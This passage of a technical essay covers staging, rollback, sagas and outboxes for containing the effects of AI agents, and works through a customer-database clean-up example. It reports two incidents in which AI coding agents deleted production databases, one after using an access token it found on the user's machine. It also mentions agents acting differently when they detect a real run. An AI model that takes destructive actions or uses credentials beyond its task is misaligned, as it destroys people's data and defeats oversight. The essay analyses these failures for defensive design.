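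Kubernetes gives each object a version. If a program tries to replace an object using an old version, the server rejects the request as a conflict. A harness could similarly store the versions of both accounts with each proposed merge, run the merges whose accounts have not changed, and set the others aside. Programmers often handle a conflict by fetching the new version and trying again. The harness should not let the agent do this after approval, because the agent would then merge a record that no reviewer had seen.

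Version checks can still miss a new legal hold. If the company keeps its register of holds separately from the accounts, a lawyer can place a hold without changing the account's version. The harness therefore has to check the register again immediately before each merge.

### Steps that depend on real results

A preview cannot include information that does not exist yet. Terraform marks some values in its plans as "known after apply", such as an address that a cloud provider assigns only when it creates a server. Kubernetes advises users not to rely on the generated names and identifiers that a dry run returns, because the real request will probably produce different ones.

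Suppose each email in the clean-up has to quote a reference number that the payment company issues only when it makes the refund. The preview can use a placeholder, since the number does not affect what the agent does next and the reviewer can read the rest of the email. But if the payment company rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired, the agent has to choose another way to pay, and the reviewer cannot see that choice before someone attempts the real refund.

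One solution is to preview the task in parts. The company approves and commits the merges, then previews the refunds using the merged accounts, and then previews the emails using the real reference numbers. This makes the later previews more accurate, but by then the earlier steps are final. A reviewer who discovers a wrong merge while reading the list of refunds can no longer reject it.

### Releasing recorded actions instead of running the agent again

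After approval, the harness has to carry out the actions that the reviewer saw. Restarting the agent with the preview setting turned off may not do this. An ordinary script usually repeats itself if the data is the same, but a language model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and in a long task a small early difference can change many later steps. If the second run replaced 2% of the 1,446 approved merges with other merges, nobody would have reviewed about 29 of the merges it made.

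Leaving the agent out of the second run is safer. During the rehearsal, the harness records every proposed tool call with its exact details, such as which two accounts to merge and which record to keep. After approval, the harness carries out those calls itself. Saved Terraform plans work on the same principle. A plan file contains the final results of Terraform's decisions, so the user cannot change the planning options when applying it, and HashiCorp states that Terraform performs only the changes listed there. Because the agent doesn't run again, it cannot act differently the second time, whether by chance or because it could tell that the run was real.

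A recording cannot adapt, however. Suppose the recorded actions merge account A into B and then B into C. If the first merge fails its version check, the harness should also hold back the second, because the reviewer approved it assuming B would contain A's records. The harness can fill in simple missing values, such as a refund's reference number, if the recording specifies which earlier result to copy them from. Anything that requires a new decision has to go back to the agent, and the agent's new proposal then needs its own preview.

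The recording also needs protection. HashiCorp warns that a saved plan stores any sensitive data in readable form, and a list of 1,446 merges would hold personal details from nearly 2,900 accounts. The harness should keep the file where the agent cannot edit it, or the agent could change the list between approval and release.

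## Staging: working on an isolated copy

With staging, the agent does the whole task on an isolated copy of the database, and the real one stays unchanged. If the agent merges two strangers' accounts in the copy, it also reads the merged record and enters any resulting refund there. The reviewer can then see the mistaken refund alongside the merge that caused it and reject both. A dry run of the merges alone cannot show such refunds.

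### Copy-on-write

Copy-on-write gives the agent an isolated copy without duplicating everything, which would be slow and take a lot of space for a large database or a whole computer. The agent starts with an empty private layer on top of the real data. When it reads a customer's record, the system checks the layer first and, finding nothing, returns the real record. When the agent changes the customer's phone number, the system puts a changed copy of the record in the layer and leaves the original alone. From then on, the agent sees the changed copy while everyone else sees the original. If the agent deletes a record, the system stores a marker in the layer that hides the record from the agent.

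The time and storage the copy needs therefore depend on how much the agent changes, not on how much data there is. The layer also shows the reviewer what to check, since it holds the differences between the agent's version and the real one. The reviewer can reject the work by discarding the layer, or accept it by telling the system to commit the differences, which applies them to the real data.

### How YoloFS stages files

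YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, uses copy-on-write for agents that work on a user's own computer. The harness runs each of the agent's commands inside it. YoloFS covers the whole computer, not just the project folder, because 42% of the harmful cases in their study of public reports reached beyond the project. Git, the version-control program, offers less protection because it tracks only selected files within a project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

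When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately and records that the file's path now leads to them. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records that the path leads nowhere. When the agent renames a file, YoloFS records only the new path. Older systems such as OverlayFS copy the whole file to rename it, which is slow for large files.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something on the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned attempt, so the user can inspect it later and the agent can go back to it. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and commits them, rejects them or leaves them staged. YoloFS identifies which programs are running on the agent's side and blocks them from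 committing or changing the access rules.

Staging does not protect against an agent reading a secret, such as the user's login key. Discarding the private layer undoes only changes, and by then the harness has usually sent the key to the company that runs the model, so any check has to happen before the agent reads the secret.

YoloFS therefore pauses a command that touches a sensitive path, shows the user the path and the operation, and waits for an answer. If none arrives in time, it denies access. The user can also set a lasting rule for a file or folder: allow everything, allow reading but ask before writing, allow reading only, ask every time, or deny everything. A rule covers the path whichever command touches it, so an agent cannot bypass it by opening the file with a different program.

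Staging works only for files on the computer. If a command asks a payment company to make a refund, discarding the staged files does not withdraw the request.

### Testing YoloFS with agents

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying code also deleted documentation and rewrote source files. In three tasks, the agent could have found the damage by reading a single short script. In five others, the damage was hidden behind a chain of scripts, and the last three used compiled programs with no source code to read. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researchers did not prompt it to look for damage.

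Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, the real files survived in all 11. In 8 tasks, the agent saw the damage in the list of changes and returned to the earlier snapshot on its own. In one of these, a program that was meant only to check code had deleted two files, and the agent remarked that this was unusual for such a tool.

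In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original, an installer overwrote the project's settings, and a repair tool reset its configuration files. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment included no users and so does not show how many would have noticed the damage.

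The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, where one command can change thousands of files, an agent might well overlook a bad deletion. There were also only 11 tasks, and they were not a random sample of such traps. Even with a random sample, a score of 8 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%.

The second experiment used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without, a difference of about one task. The user had to step in 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without. Most of the reduction came from tasks inside the project folder, where YoloFS never asked for permission because the user could still reject any change. For files outside the project, the rates were closer, at 0.9 with YoloFS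 and 1.1 without.

Another harness, OpenAI's Codex, matched both results: it succeeded in every task and needed the user 0.4 times per task. Codex first runs a command in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asks the user only if the command fails there. In the experiment on hidden damage, it therefore asked permission to run the commands outside the sandbox, but its requests showed only the command, not the damage.

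Zhong and colleagues counted only the points at which the agent could not continue without the user, so their count of interruptions leaves out the final review. A test program approved every request automatically. The result shows that staging can replace many small interruptions with one review at the end, but not how long that review takes or how carefully people do it.

YoloFS adds little delay. Reading and writing a large staged file was at most 2% slower than on an ordinary Linux file system, whereas OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. In a test using a realistic series of changes to the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. A person who spent one second on each of those files would need nearly 28 hours, so reviewers need summaries and automatic checks far more than a faster file system.

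Copy-on-write also lets an agent try several approaches at once with little overhead. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, a file system in which making a new copy takes the same time however large the original is. The paper also proposes an addition to Linux that runs several attempts side by side, where only the first to commit is kept. Any check therefore has to happen before an attempt commits, or a bad attempt could be kept because it finished first.

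### Branching a database

Database developers call a writable copy of this kind a branch. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a PostgreSQL hosting service, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than humans did.

Neon makes a branch by marking a position in the database's log of changes and starting a separate server for the new branch. Another database, Dolt, stores data in a tree much as Git does, so a new branch is just a pointer to an existing version. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that creating a branch took 25 times as long on Neon as on Dolt, but Dolt's reads became between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. None of the six systems tested completed all five simulated workloads within two hours.

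These workloads were much more demanding than the customer clean-up. One of them needed 1,000 branches, while Neon's service allowed only 20 live ones at a time. The company needs one branch, or perhaps a few to compare several attempts. It should be more concerned with how to see what the agent changed and merge those changes into the original database. Of the systems in the study, only Dolt had full built-in support for comparing and merging branches.

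### Bringing the changes back

While the agent works on its branch, customers go on changing the real records. If the company simply replaced the live table with the agent's version, it would lose every change that customers had made in the meantime. *Git4Data* (2026), which describes a version-control system for database tables, avoids this with a three-way merge. (Merging a branch into the live database is a separate operation from merging two customers' accounts.) The system compares each row in the branch with the same row in the live table and in the version from which both started:

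| Who has changed the row since the branch began? | What the live table contains after the merge |
|---|---|
| Nobody | The original row |
| Only a customer | The customer's version |
| Only the agent | The agent's version |
| Both | Depends on the rule for conflicts |

The user chooses one of three rules for conflicts. FAIL abandons the whole merge, SKIP keeps the live version of the row, and ACCEPT takes the version from the branch.

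None of these rules works well for the clean-up. Suppose the agent merges account B into account A by moving B's payments to A and deleting B. Meanwhile, B's owner updates their address, so B's row is in conflict. SKIP keeps B but still moves its payments to A, which leaves the customer with two accounts, one without its payment history. ACCEPT deletes B along with the new address. FAIL does no damage, but it rejects about 1,200 merges because of one address. It would be better to set aside all the changes from that one merge and have the agent propose it again.

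A three-way merge can also miss a conflict. Suppose the agent's branch dates from Monday, and on Tuesday an employee refunds one of the double charges. The branch still shows the double charge, so on Wednesday the agent enters its own refund. The two refunds are separate rows with different numbers, so the merge keeps both and the customer gets $120. The merge compares only the rows each side wrote, so it doesn't detect that the agent relied on an outdated payment record. Before committing a refund, the harness should check that the payment records the agent used have not changed since the branch was created.

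Estimates of how often conflicts occur vary widely. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for data pipelines, which are programs that build a series of tables, each from the ones before. It reports ten conflicts per 100,000 attempted merges. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) tested 747 pairs of code changes that agents had proposed at the same time, and found conflicting text in 19.8% of pairs by the same agent and 41.7% of pairs by different agents. The difference makes sense because GitLake's tables are the output of code and conflict only when two people or agents change that code at once, whereas the agents on GitHub were all editing code.

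The number of conflicts in the customer database depends mainly on how long the branch stays open, so neither rate applies there. About 1,200 merges involve 2,400 accounts, or 6% of the 40,000. If 200 customers a day update their records, spread evenly across the accounts, a branch open for one day will have about 12 conflicts, and one open for a week will have about 84. Short-lived branches are therefore easier to bring back into the live database, but they give the reviewer less time.

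### Publishing everything or nothing

A pipeline that writes directly to production can fail halfway and leave new tables next to old ones that no longer match them. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025) proposes running each pipeline on its own copy-on-write branch and merging only if the whole run succeeds, so other programs read either all of the new tables or none. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) adds automatic tests that run on the branch before the merge. If a run fails, its branch is kept so people can inspect it.

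GitLake works the same way, and the company behind it, Bauplan, can require a person to approve each merge into production. Branches are quick enough to create for every run. With hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, 95% took about 80 milliseconds or less. Sheng and colleagues expect human review to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can produce branches faster than people can check them.

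Sheng and colleagues built a formal model of the system, searched it for sequences of steps that lead to inconsistent data, and found one. A run fails after updating its first table, another agent starts a new branch from the failed run's branch, and that agent later merges its work into production along with the mismatched tables. Forbidding branches from failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from repairing a failed run without starting over. Sheng and colleagues have not yet settled on a solution.

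### What the copy leaves out

An agent often depends on several systems at once, and a copy of only some of them can mislead it. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a Python session connected to a database. If the harness branches only the database, the session still holds outdated information about the tables. If it branches only the session, the agent's experimental changes go to the shared database. The researchers' prototype can save the state of files and running programs together. In preliminary tests, it took 1.46 seconds to save one gigabyte, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

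No copy contains the payment company or the customers' inboxes. A stand-in for the payment company can replay recorded responses or use a model to predict them, but it may accept a refund that the real company would reject. The agent may then base the rest of its work on a refund that never happens. Emails don't have this problem, because the harness can hold them.

A copy that is still connected to the real service is worse. The company might copy its customer software along with its settings, which include the password for its account with the payment company. A refund in the staging copy would then pay out real money, even though the rest of the copy is isolated.

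### Two agents that reached production

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only the company's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* that a single request had wiped the database and its backups.

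Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to ask Railway to delete a production volume, a unit of storage. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway had not made this choice obvious. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted the volume immediately.

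*AI agent goes rogue* (robotcentral) reports that when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". Railway's account does not depend on this explanation. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the company got its data back two days later. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

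In the second case, the agent mistook the live database for a disposable copy. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which dates the case to July 28, describes a developer who gave a Claude Opus 5 agent access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. Some versions of Prisma test changes in a "shadow database", which they wipe at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a structure, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database.

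Prisma wiped all 22 tables, then began rebuilding them from outdated instructions that left out two of them, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The losses included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, though the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These details come largely from the developer's own posts. Prisma agrees about the danger. Its account, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), explains that pasting one address into the wrong field was enough to erase a real database, and that the only protection was a warning in the documentation.

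This command was meant only to make a comparison, so a person approving it by name could easily have taken it for a harmless preview.

### What isolation requires

Both agents had the means to change production while they were working on something else. To prevent this, the agent's credentials have to be valid only for the copy. Its machine must not hold any others, because an agent that hits an obstacle may search the disk for a way around it. Calling the environment "staging" or telling the agent to stay there is not enough. A system such as YoloFS could have asked the user before the PocketOS agent opened the file containing the token, if the user's rules covered that file. But once the agent had the token, no file system could have stopped Railway from accepting it.

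The company should also block network connections from the agent's machine to production. In the July case, this would have stopped Prisma from reaching the live database even with the right address and password. It would not have protected PocketOS, because Railway's interface managed staging and production at the same address. Only a narrower token could have separated them, so companies need both network blocks and narrow tokens.

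If the agent cannot reach production, something else has to commit its changes, such as a separate program that holds the production credentials and applies only the changes a reviewer has approved. Madden says that Prisma plans a service like this, which would test a change on a duplicate of the production database and make a backup before running it in production. The agent would hold a token for requesting changes and never the database's password. The token also needs limits, because if it lets the agent request a change to production without review, the company has the same problem that PocketOS had.

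Tools can also check that they are working on the right database. Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database, and each database now stores a record of its structure's version. Prisma won't apply a change that starts from a different version. This catches many mix-ups, but it can't distinguish a faithful copy from the original, because both have the same structure. A tool that needs to wipe a database would be safer if it required a marker that someone added when creating the database as a disposable copy.

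The copy needs protection too, because the branch of the customer database contains the real names and payments of 40,000 people. If the agent sends them to an outside website, the harm is the same as if it had taken them from production. Ang, Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish protecting the state of a system, which branching does, from controlling where its data can go, which needs separate rules. It is more practical to keep the real names and cut off the agent's access to the outside world while it works on the merges than to replace the names with invented ones, which would protect the customers but remove much of what the agent needs to recognise duplicates.

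The company can test most of this before the task begins. An employee can use the agent's environment to try to connect to the production database, search the disk for passwords and tokens, and ask the hosting provider to list everything the agent's token can reach. If the list includes a production volume, the company should replace the token before the agent starts work.

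## Undoing what has been done: checkpoints, rollback and compensation

The company can reject staged work by discarding the copy, but only until it commits the changes. After that, anyone who finds a mistake has to undo it in the live system, either by rolling back to a saved checkpoint or by taking a compensating action, such as asking a customer to return a refund.

### Sagas

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to undo long transactions, which they called a saga. An ordinary database transaction may lock the records it uses until it finishes, which is impractical if it takes hours or involves several organisations. As Chang and Geng (2025) explain in *SagaLLM*, a saga splits the work into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each commits on its own and has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step j fails, the system compensates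 for the earlier steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The failed step needs no compensation, because each step either takes effect completely or not at all. For one customer in the clean-up, the saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensation | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Save both accounts, then merge them | Restore the saved accounts | Nothing, if nobody has used the merged account |
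| Refund $60 | Ask for the money back or write it off | Possibly a loss of $60 |
| Email the customer about the refund | Send a correction | Two emails |

If the harness checks the names just before the email and finds that the accounts belong to two different people, the third step fails. The company then recovers the refund and splits the accounts, in that order. If it split the accounts first, it would have to work out which of the two customers had received the $60.

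The correction email is a compensation only in a loose sense. Restoring the saved accounts undoes the merge, but sending a correction leaves the first email in the customer's inbox, and the customer may already have spent the promised $60.

The company also has to choose how much work to put in one saga. If the whole clean-up were a single saga and the last refund failed, the system would undo 1,200 merges and 299 refunds, most of them correct. Using one saga per customer avoids this. Either way, a saga starts compensating only when a step fails. Merging two strangers' accounts produces no error, so a person or an automated check has to notice that the result is wrong.

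### Deciding when to undo

In *GoEX*, an early proposal for agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code before it runs. Their program, also called GoEX, therefore carries out the agent's action first and lets the user decide afterwards whether to undo it. How well this works depends on how much access the program has. It can restore an earlier version of a database that it controls, but to restore an email deleted from a service such as Gmail, it may need to have saved a copy beforehand.

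For actions that cannot be undone, Patil and colleagues proposed "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them. In the clean-up, the company could limit its loss to $18,000 by capping the agent at 300 refunds of $60. But the cap would not help anyone find a wrong refund, and a ban on sending emails would rule out part of the task. Judging results is also easier only when there are few of them, and the clean-up has 1,800.

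*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automates the decision to undo a repair for agents that fix faulty cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes things worse. STRATUS keeps a stack of records, each listing a command, the resource it changed and that resource's earlier state. The undo agent reverses the commands in the stack, latest first, without making judgements of its own. STRATUS rejects commands it could not reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

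STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by measuring the severity of the system's state *s*:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service guarantees, |L| is the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are positive weights. A complete crash has infinite severity. The repair agent may run up to 20 commands, and STRATUS then keeps the repair only if severity is no higher than before. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, a faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent restores the original state. Because STRATUS reverses any repair that ends with higher severity, severity between repairs can never exceed its starting value.

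That proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo works exactly. It doesn't cover severity during a repair, so users would still experience the severities of 24 and 30. It also covers only what μ measures, so a repair that deleted customer data without setting off an alert would pass. A rule like this could backfire in the clean-up if the company measured progress by the number of suspected duplicates left, because every wrong merge would improve the score.

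Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. STRATUS solved nine, while the benchmark's own agent solved six. STRATUS solved two when limited to one attempt per problem, and three when it could retry but not undo its failed repairs. Retrying therefore helped little unless the agent could start from a clean state. Undo also cut the time with retries from 1,222 to 812 seconds per problem. Still, STRATUS took more than three times as long as the benchmark's own agent and cost about four times as much.

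On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. However, in eight of the benchmark's problems it relied on restarting the affected components, which cleared the simulated faults but would not fix a real configuration error. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists benchmark results as the evidence for STRATUS, whereas several other cloud-operations agents have results from production use.

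### Writing the compensation before the action

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM applies sagas to agents that book travel. In their example, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to Berlin, continue to Cologne and return home for at most $5,000. A language model proposes itineraries and the user chooses one. Before booking anything, SagaLLM pairs each of the five bookings with its cancellation. It also stores confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and a graph of which bookings depend on which others. If a booking fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to decide what to cancel, and the model replans only the affected part of the trip.

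Preparing compensations in advance is useful because the agent may no longer have the details when something goes wrong, especially if the harness has compacted its session. It also shows the company which steps have no compensation while there is still time to postpone them. The company can then test a compensation on its staging copy, for example by merging two accounts, splitting them again from the saved records and comparing the result with the originals.

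The SagaLLM experiments provide little evidence of how often real compensations succeed, because they used planning problems, such as rearranging a family's Thanksgiving dinner after the father's flight was delayed. Undoing a step meant cancelling an entry in a schedule, which cannot fail the way a hotel cancellation can.

### When nobody knows whether a step happened

A saga also depends on an accurate record of which steps took effect. The payment company might make a refund and then lose its connection before it can confirm. If the agent tries again, the customer may be refunded twice and receive $120. If the refund failed but the harness treats it as complete and tries to reverse it, the customer may be asked to return money that never arrived.

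*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with lost confirmations. Each task ran twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a confirmation lost after the action had taken effect. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they completed only 47% of the tasks they had completed normally. Simply retrying the call duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The main experiment used two small open models, but the researchers found a similar gap with commercial ones.

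The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to each intended payment. If the payment provider receives the same key twice, it returns the first result and does not pay again. In the three tasks whose servers supported keys, the keys eliminated duplicates and raised the success rate to 100%. Most of the other servers ignored the keys, so the duplicate rate across all 12 tasks fell only from 53% to 45%. Before starting the refunds, the company should find out whether its payment provider supports keys. If not, the harness needs to look up any refund whose outcome is uncertain before trying it again.

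### How far back to go

Sometimes every step succeeds but the instructions change, as when a lawyer places an account under hold in the middle of the clean-up. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule called earliest-conflict rollback for deciding how much work to undo. Their program goes through the agent's actions from the beginning. For each action that is compensable or irreversible, it asks a language model whether the action is compatible with the updated instructions, and it stops at the first one that is not. If that is action *i*, the program does the following:

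1. It keeps actions 1 to *i* − 1.
2. It undoes action *i* and everything after it, using inverses for reversible actions and compensations for compensable ones. Irreversible actions go to a separate fallback procedure.
3. It cuts the agent's context back to the end of action *i* − 1, and the agent plans the rest of the task under the new instructions.

Zhai and colleagues prove that rolling back to *i* − 1 minimises the cost of compensation plus the cost of discarded work, under three assumptions. The first is that a stretch of work is compatible with the new instructions exactly when all its compensable and irreversible actions are. The other two are that going further back never reduces the cost of compensation or the amount of discarded work. Stopping later than *i* − 1 would leave the conflict in place, and going back further would not reduce the total cost.

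The proof compares only plans that keep everything before some point and undo everything after it, and such plans often undo more than necessary. If the company labels merges as compensable and the new hold affects the tenth of 1,200 merges, the rule undoes that merge and the 1,190 that follow, although nearly all of them are unrelated to the held account. With a dependency graph like SagaLLM's, the company could undo only the tenth merge and the later actions that relied on it.

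If the company labels merges as reversible, the rule would instead miss the held account, because it skips reversible actions when checking for conflicts. The published algorithm also undoes actions in the order the agent took them, whereas a saga undoes the most recent action first. The order doesn't matter for unrelated accounts, but the algorithm's order would fail if the agent had merged A into B and then B into C.

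In the main experiment, which used simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, earliest-conflict rollback discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run. Undoing everything and restarting discarded 11.41, or 14.6 times as many. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of the final result was 3.07 with rollback and 3.17 with a restart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Telling the agent about the new instruction and letting it continue without undoing anything scored 2.78. Rollback did not save computation, since the model processed about 17% more text than with a restart.

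The ratio of 14.6 depends heavily on when the new instruction arrives. It always came right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so there was seldom more than one action to discard. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing, using a scripted program in place of the model. When the instruction arrived after all the compensable and irreversible actions, rollback discarded 2.10 actions and a restart discarded 7.67, a ratio of less than four.

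The quality result also varied by model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rolling back scored 2.07, restarting scored 2.48, and ignoring the new instruction scored 2.08. An agent benefits from a rollback only if it replans well afterward.

### Testing recovery

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested how well their system, Cordon, restores an agent's workspace. They scripted five failures and ran 15 trials. In each trial, they carried out a bad step, rolled it back and checked whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with Git, which many programmers would use to recover. Git's restore and reset commands each left a median of 73 differences from the original files, and the task could not continue in any trial. Those commands restore only files that Git tracks, so they leave behind any new files from the failed step.

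When Git's clean command, which deletes untracked files, was run after reset, the task could continue in 12 of 15 trials. In the other three, Git did not restore changed file permissions. In a real project, the clean command can also delete a user's own work if they have not yet added it to Git. Cordon restored the workspace fully in all 15 trials. Its rollback took about 4 milliseconds, compared with 11 to 22 for the Git methods, because it had kept the agent's changes separate and only needed to discard them. But Cordon was slower when the failed step and the final check were included, taking 179 milliseconds compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods. These tests show that a code repository is not a complete checkpoint, but they cover only five failures, all chosen by Cordon's designers.

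Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery during customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They gave every tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Some calls failed before they did anything, while others took effect but returned no result, timed out or arrived twice. Compensations could fail too. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving partial changes, duplicates or unfinished compensations.

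Their system, Atomix, achieved clean success in 17 of 30 tasks, or 57%. Checkpoint and replay, which returns the agent to a saved state and repeats its calls, succeeded in 16, or 53%. The two were statistically tied, both here and when the researchers used all 114 tasks. The other six methods, including saga-style compensation, had clean success rates of 0 to 7%. These low rates are less surprising given that each call had a 30% chance of a fault, so a task with ten calls had only about a 3% chance of avoiding faults entirely. The researchers chose the 30% rate to put the methods under stress, and real services should fail much less often.

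Checkpoint and replay did worse when the agent could send real emails. In the test where none of 500 messages should have been sent, checkpoint and replay let 200 through and saga compensation let 400 through. Atomix let none through when its labels were correct. A saga starts compensating only after the email has been sent. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't recall the email either, and replaying the call may send another copy.

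### What rollback misses

A rollback can work as designed and still leave harm behind. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) acknowledge this in *Agentic Transaction*, where their definition of an agent transaction requires a failed one to roll back or compensate for only its "recoverable" effects.

People may see an effect before it is undone. Each step of a saga commits separately, so after the agent merges two strangers' accounts in the live database, either of them can log in and read the other's payment history. Splitting the accounts an hour later corrects the database but doesn't undo the disclosure. Atomix has the same limitation with effects it carries out immediately, such as hotel bookings.

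People may also have changed the data in the meantime. If 12 merges are wrong and the company restores yesterday's checkpoint of the whole database, it loses the other 1,188 merges and the updates that 200 customers made during the day. Restoring only the 24 accounts in the wrong merges does much less damage. If updates are spread evenly over the 40,000 customers, the chance that any of those 24 changed something that day is only about 11%. After a month, the company should expect three or four of them to have made changes. STRATUS avoids conflicts between its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time, but a company cannot lock its customers out of their accounts for a month.

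Compensations can fail too. A customer may refuse to return the $60, or the hotel's deadline for free cancellation may pass while the harness is retrying. Atomix marks such effects as unresolved and reports them to whoever runs the system. This is better than reporting that the whole task has been undone, but someone still has to deal with each case. A compensation also needs its own idempotency key. Otherwise, if the confirmation is lost while the harness is taking back a refund, the harness could retry and take the $60 twice.

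A checkpoint helps only if someone notices the mistake while the checkpoint still exists. Patil and colleagues point out that keeping many versions of a system's state takes a lot of memory and computing power, so a company will usually delete old ones. Suppose an agent merges 1,200 pairs of customer accounts and gets 12 wrong. A reviewer who checks a random sample of 50 merges has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the wrong ones. The company might then delete the checkpoint after a week and learn of the first wrong merge a month later, when a customer complains. Keeping the 2,400 original accounts, with lists of their payments and invoices, would take far less storage than keeping a checkpoint of everything. Staff could then still split the wrongly merged accounts, although they would have to work out which of the past month's payments belonged to which customer.

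## Staged commits: holding effects back until the task is checked

No checkpoint or compensating action can recall an email, so the company has to catch mistakes in the 300 emails before they go out. With a staged commit, the agent works through the whole task, but its emails and other outgoing effects stay in an outbox until the work passes a check.

The outbox comes from business software. A shop's program may need to save an order and send a message about it. If it sends the message and then fails to save the order, the message is false. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* describes the usual solution, in which the program stores the message in the database as part of the same transaction as the order, and a separate program sends it afterwards. If the database rolls back the transaction, the message never goes out. An agent's outbox works the same way, except that the harness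 also checks the agent's work before it releases anything.

### Prepare, validate, then commit or abort

Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, treats a whole task as one transaction with three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but Cordon makes its file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing effects in the outbox. Each entry in the outbox records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, whether the agent has authority to send it, and whether it has gone out.
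2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the links between results together.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the transaction passes, Cordon applies the changes and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the entries.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C*ₜ*) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

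As before, C*ₜ* stands for the constraints in force at time *t*. E is the set of outgoing effects, W the local writes and D the local deletions. In words, Cordon may commit only if the whole transaction satisfies the current constraints, every outgoing effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo the local changes. If one email has already left, the second condition fails and Cordon may not commit, even if the other two hold.

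Most of the difficulty lies in defining "valid", which the formula does not do. Chen and colleagues define it with a list of rules. One forbids any flow of secret information to an unauthorised destination. Another limits each human approval to one action, one destination and one period of time.

### A violation spread over several calls

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads the service's logs, which contain an API key (a password that programs use). It runs commands to summarise the errors, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message to the team on Slack, a workplace chat service. A check on each call would probably approve all of them, because an investigator has to read the logs, summarising them is routine, and the team expects to hear about the failure. But the message draws on a summary of logs that contain the API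 key, so it may reveal the key to everyone in the channel.

Cordon records which results went into which others, so it has the chain log → summary → message. It forbids any such chain from a secret to a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. The chain is the same whether the agent copies the key exactly or encodes it, while a filter that searches outgoing messages for the key would catch an exact copy but could miss an encoded one.

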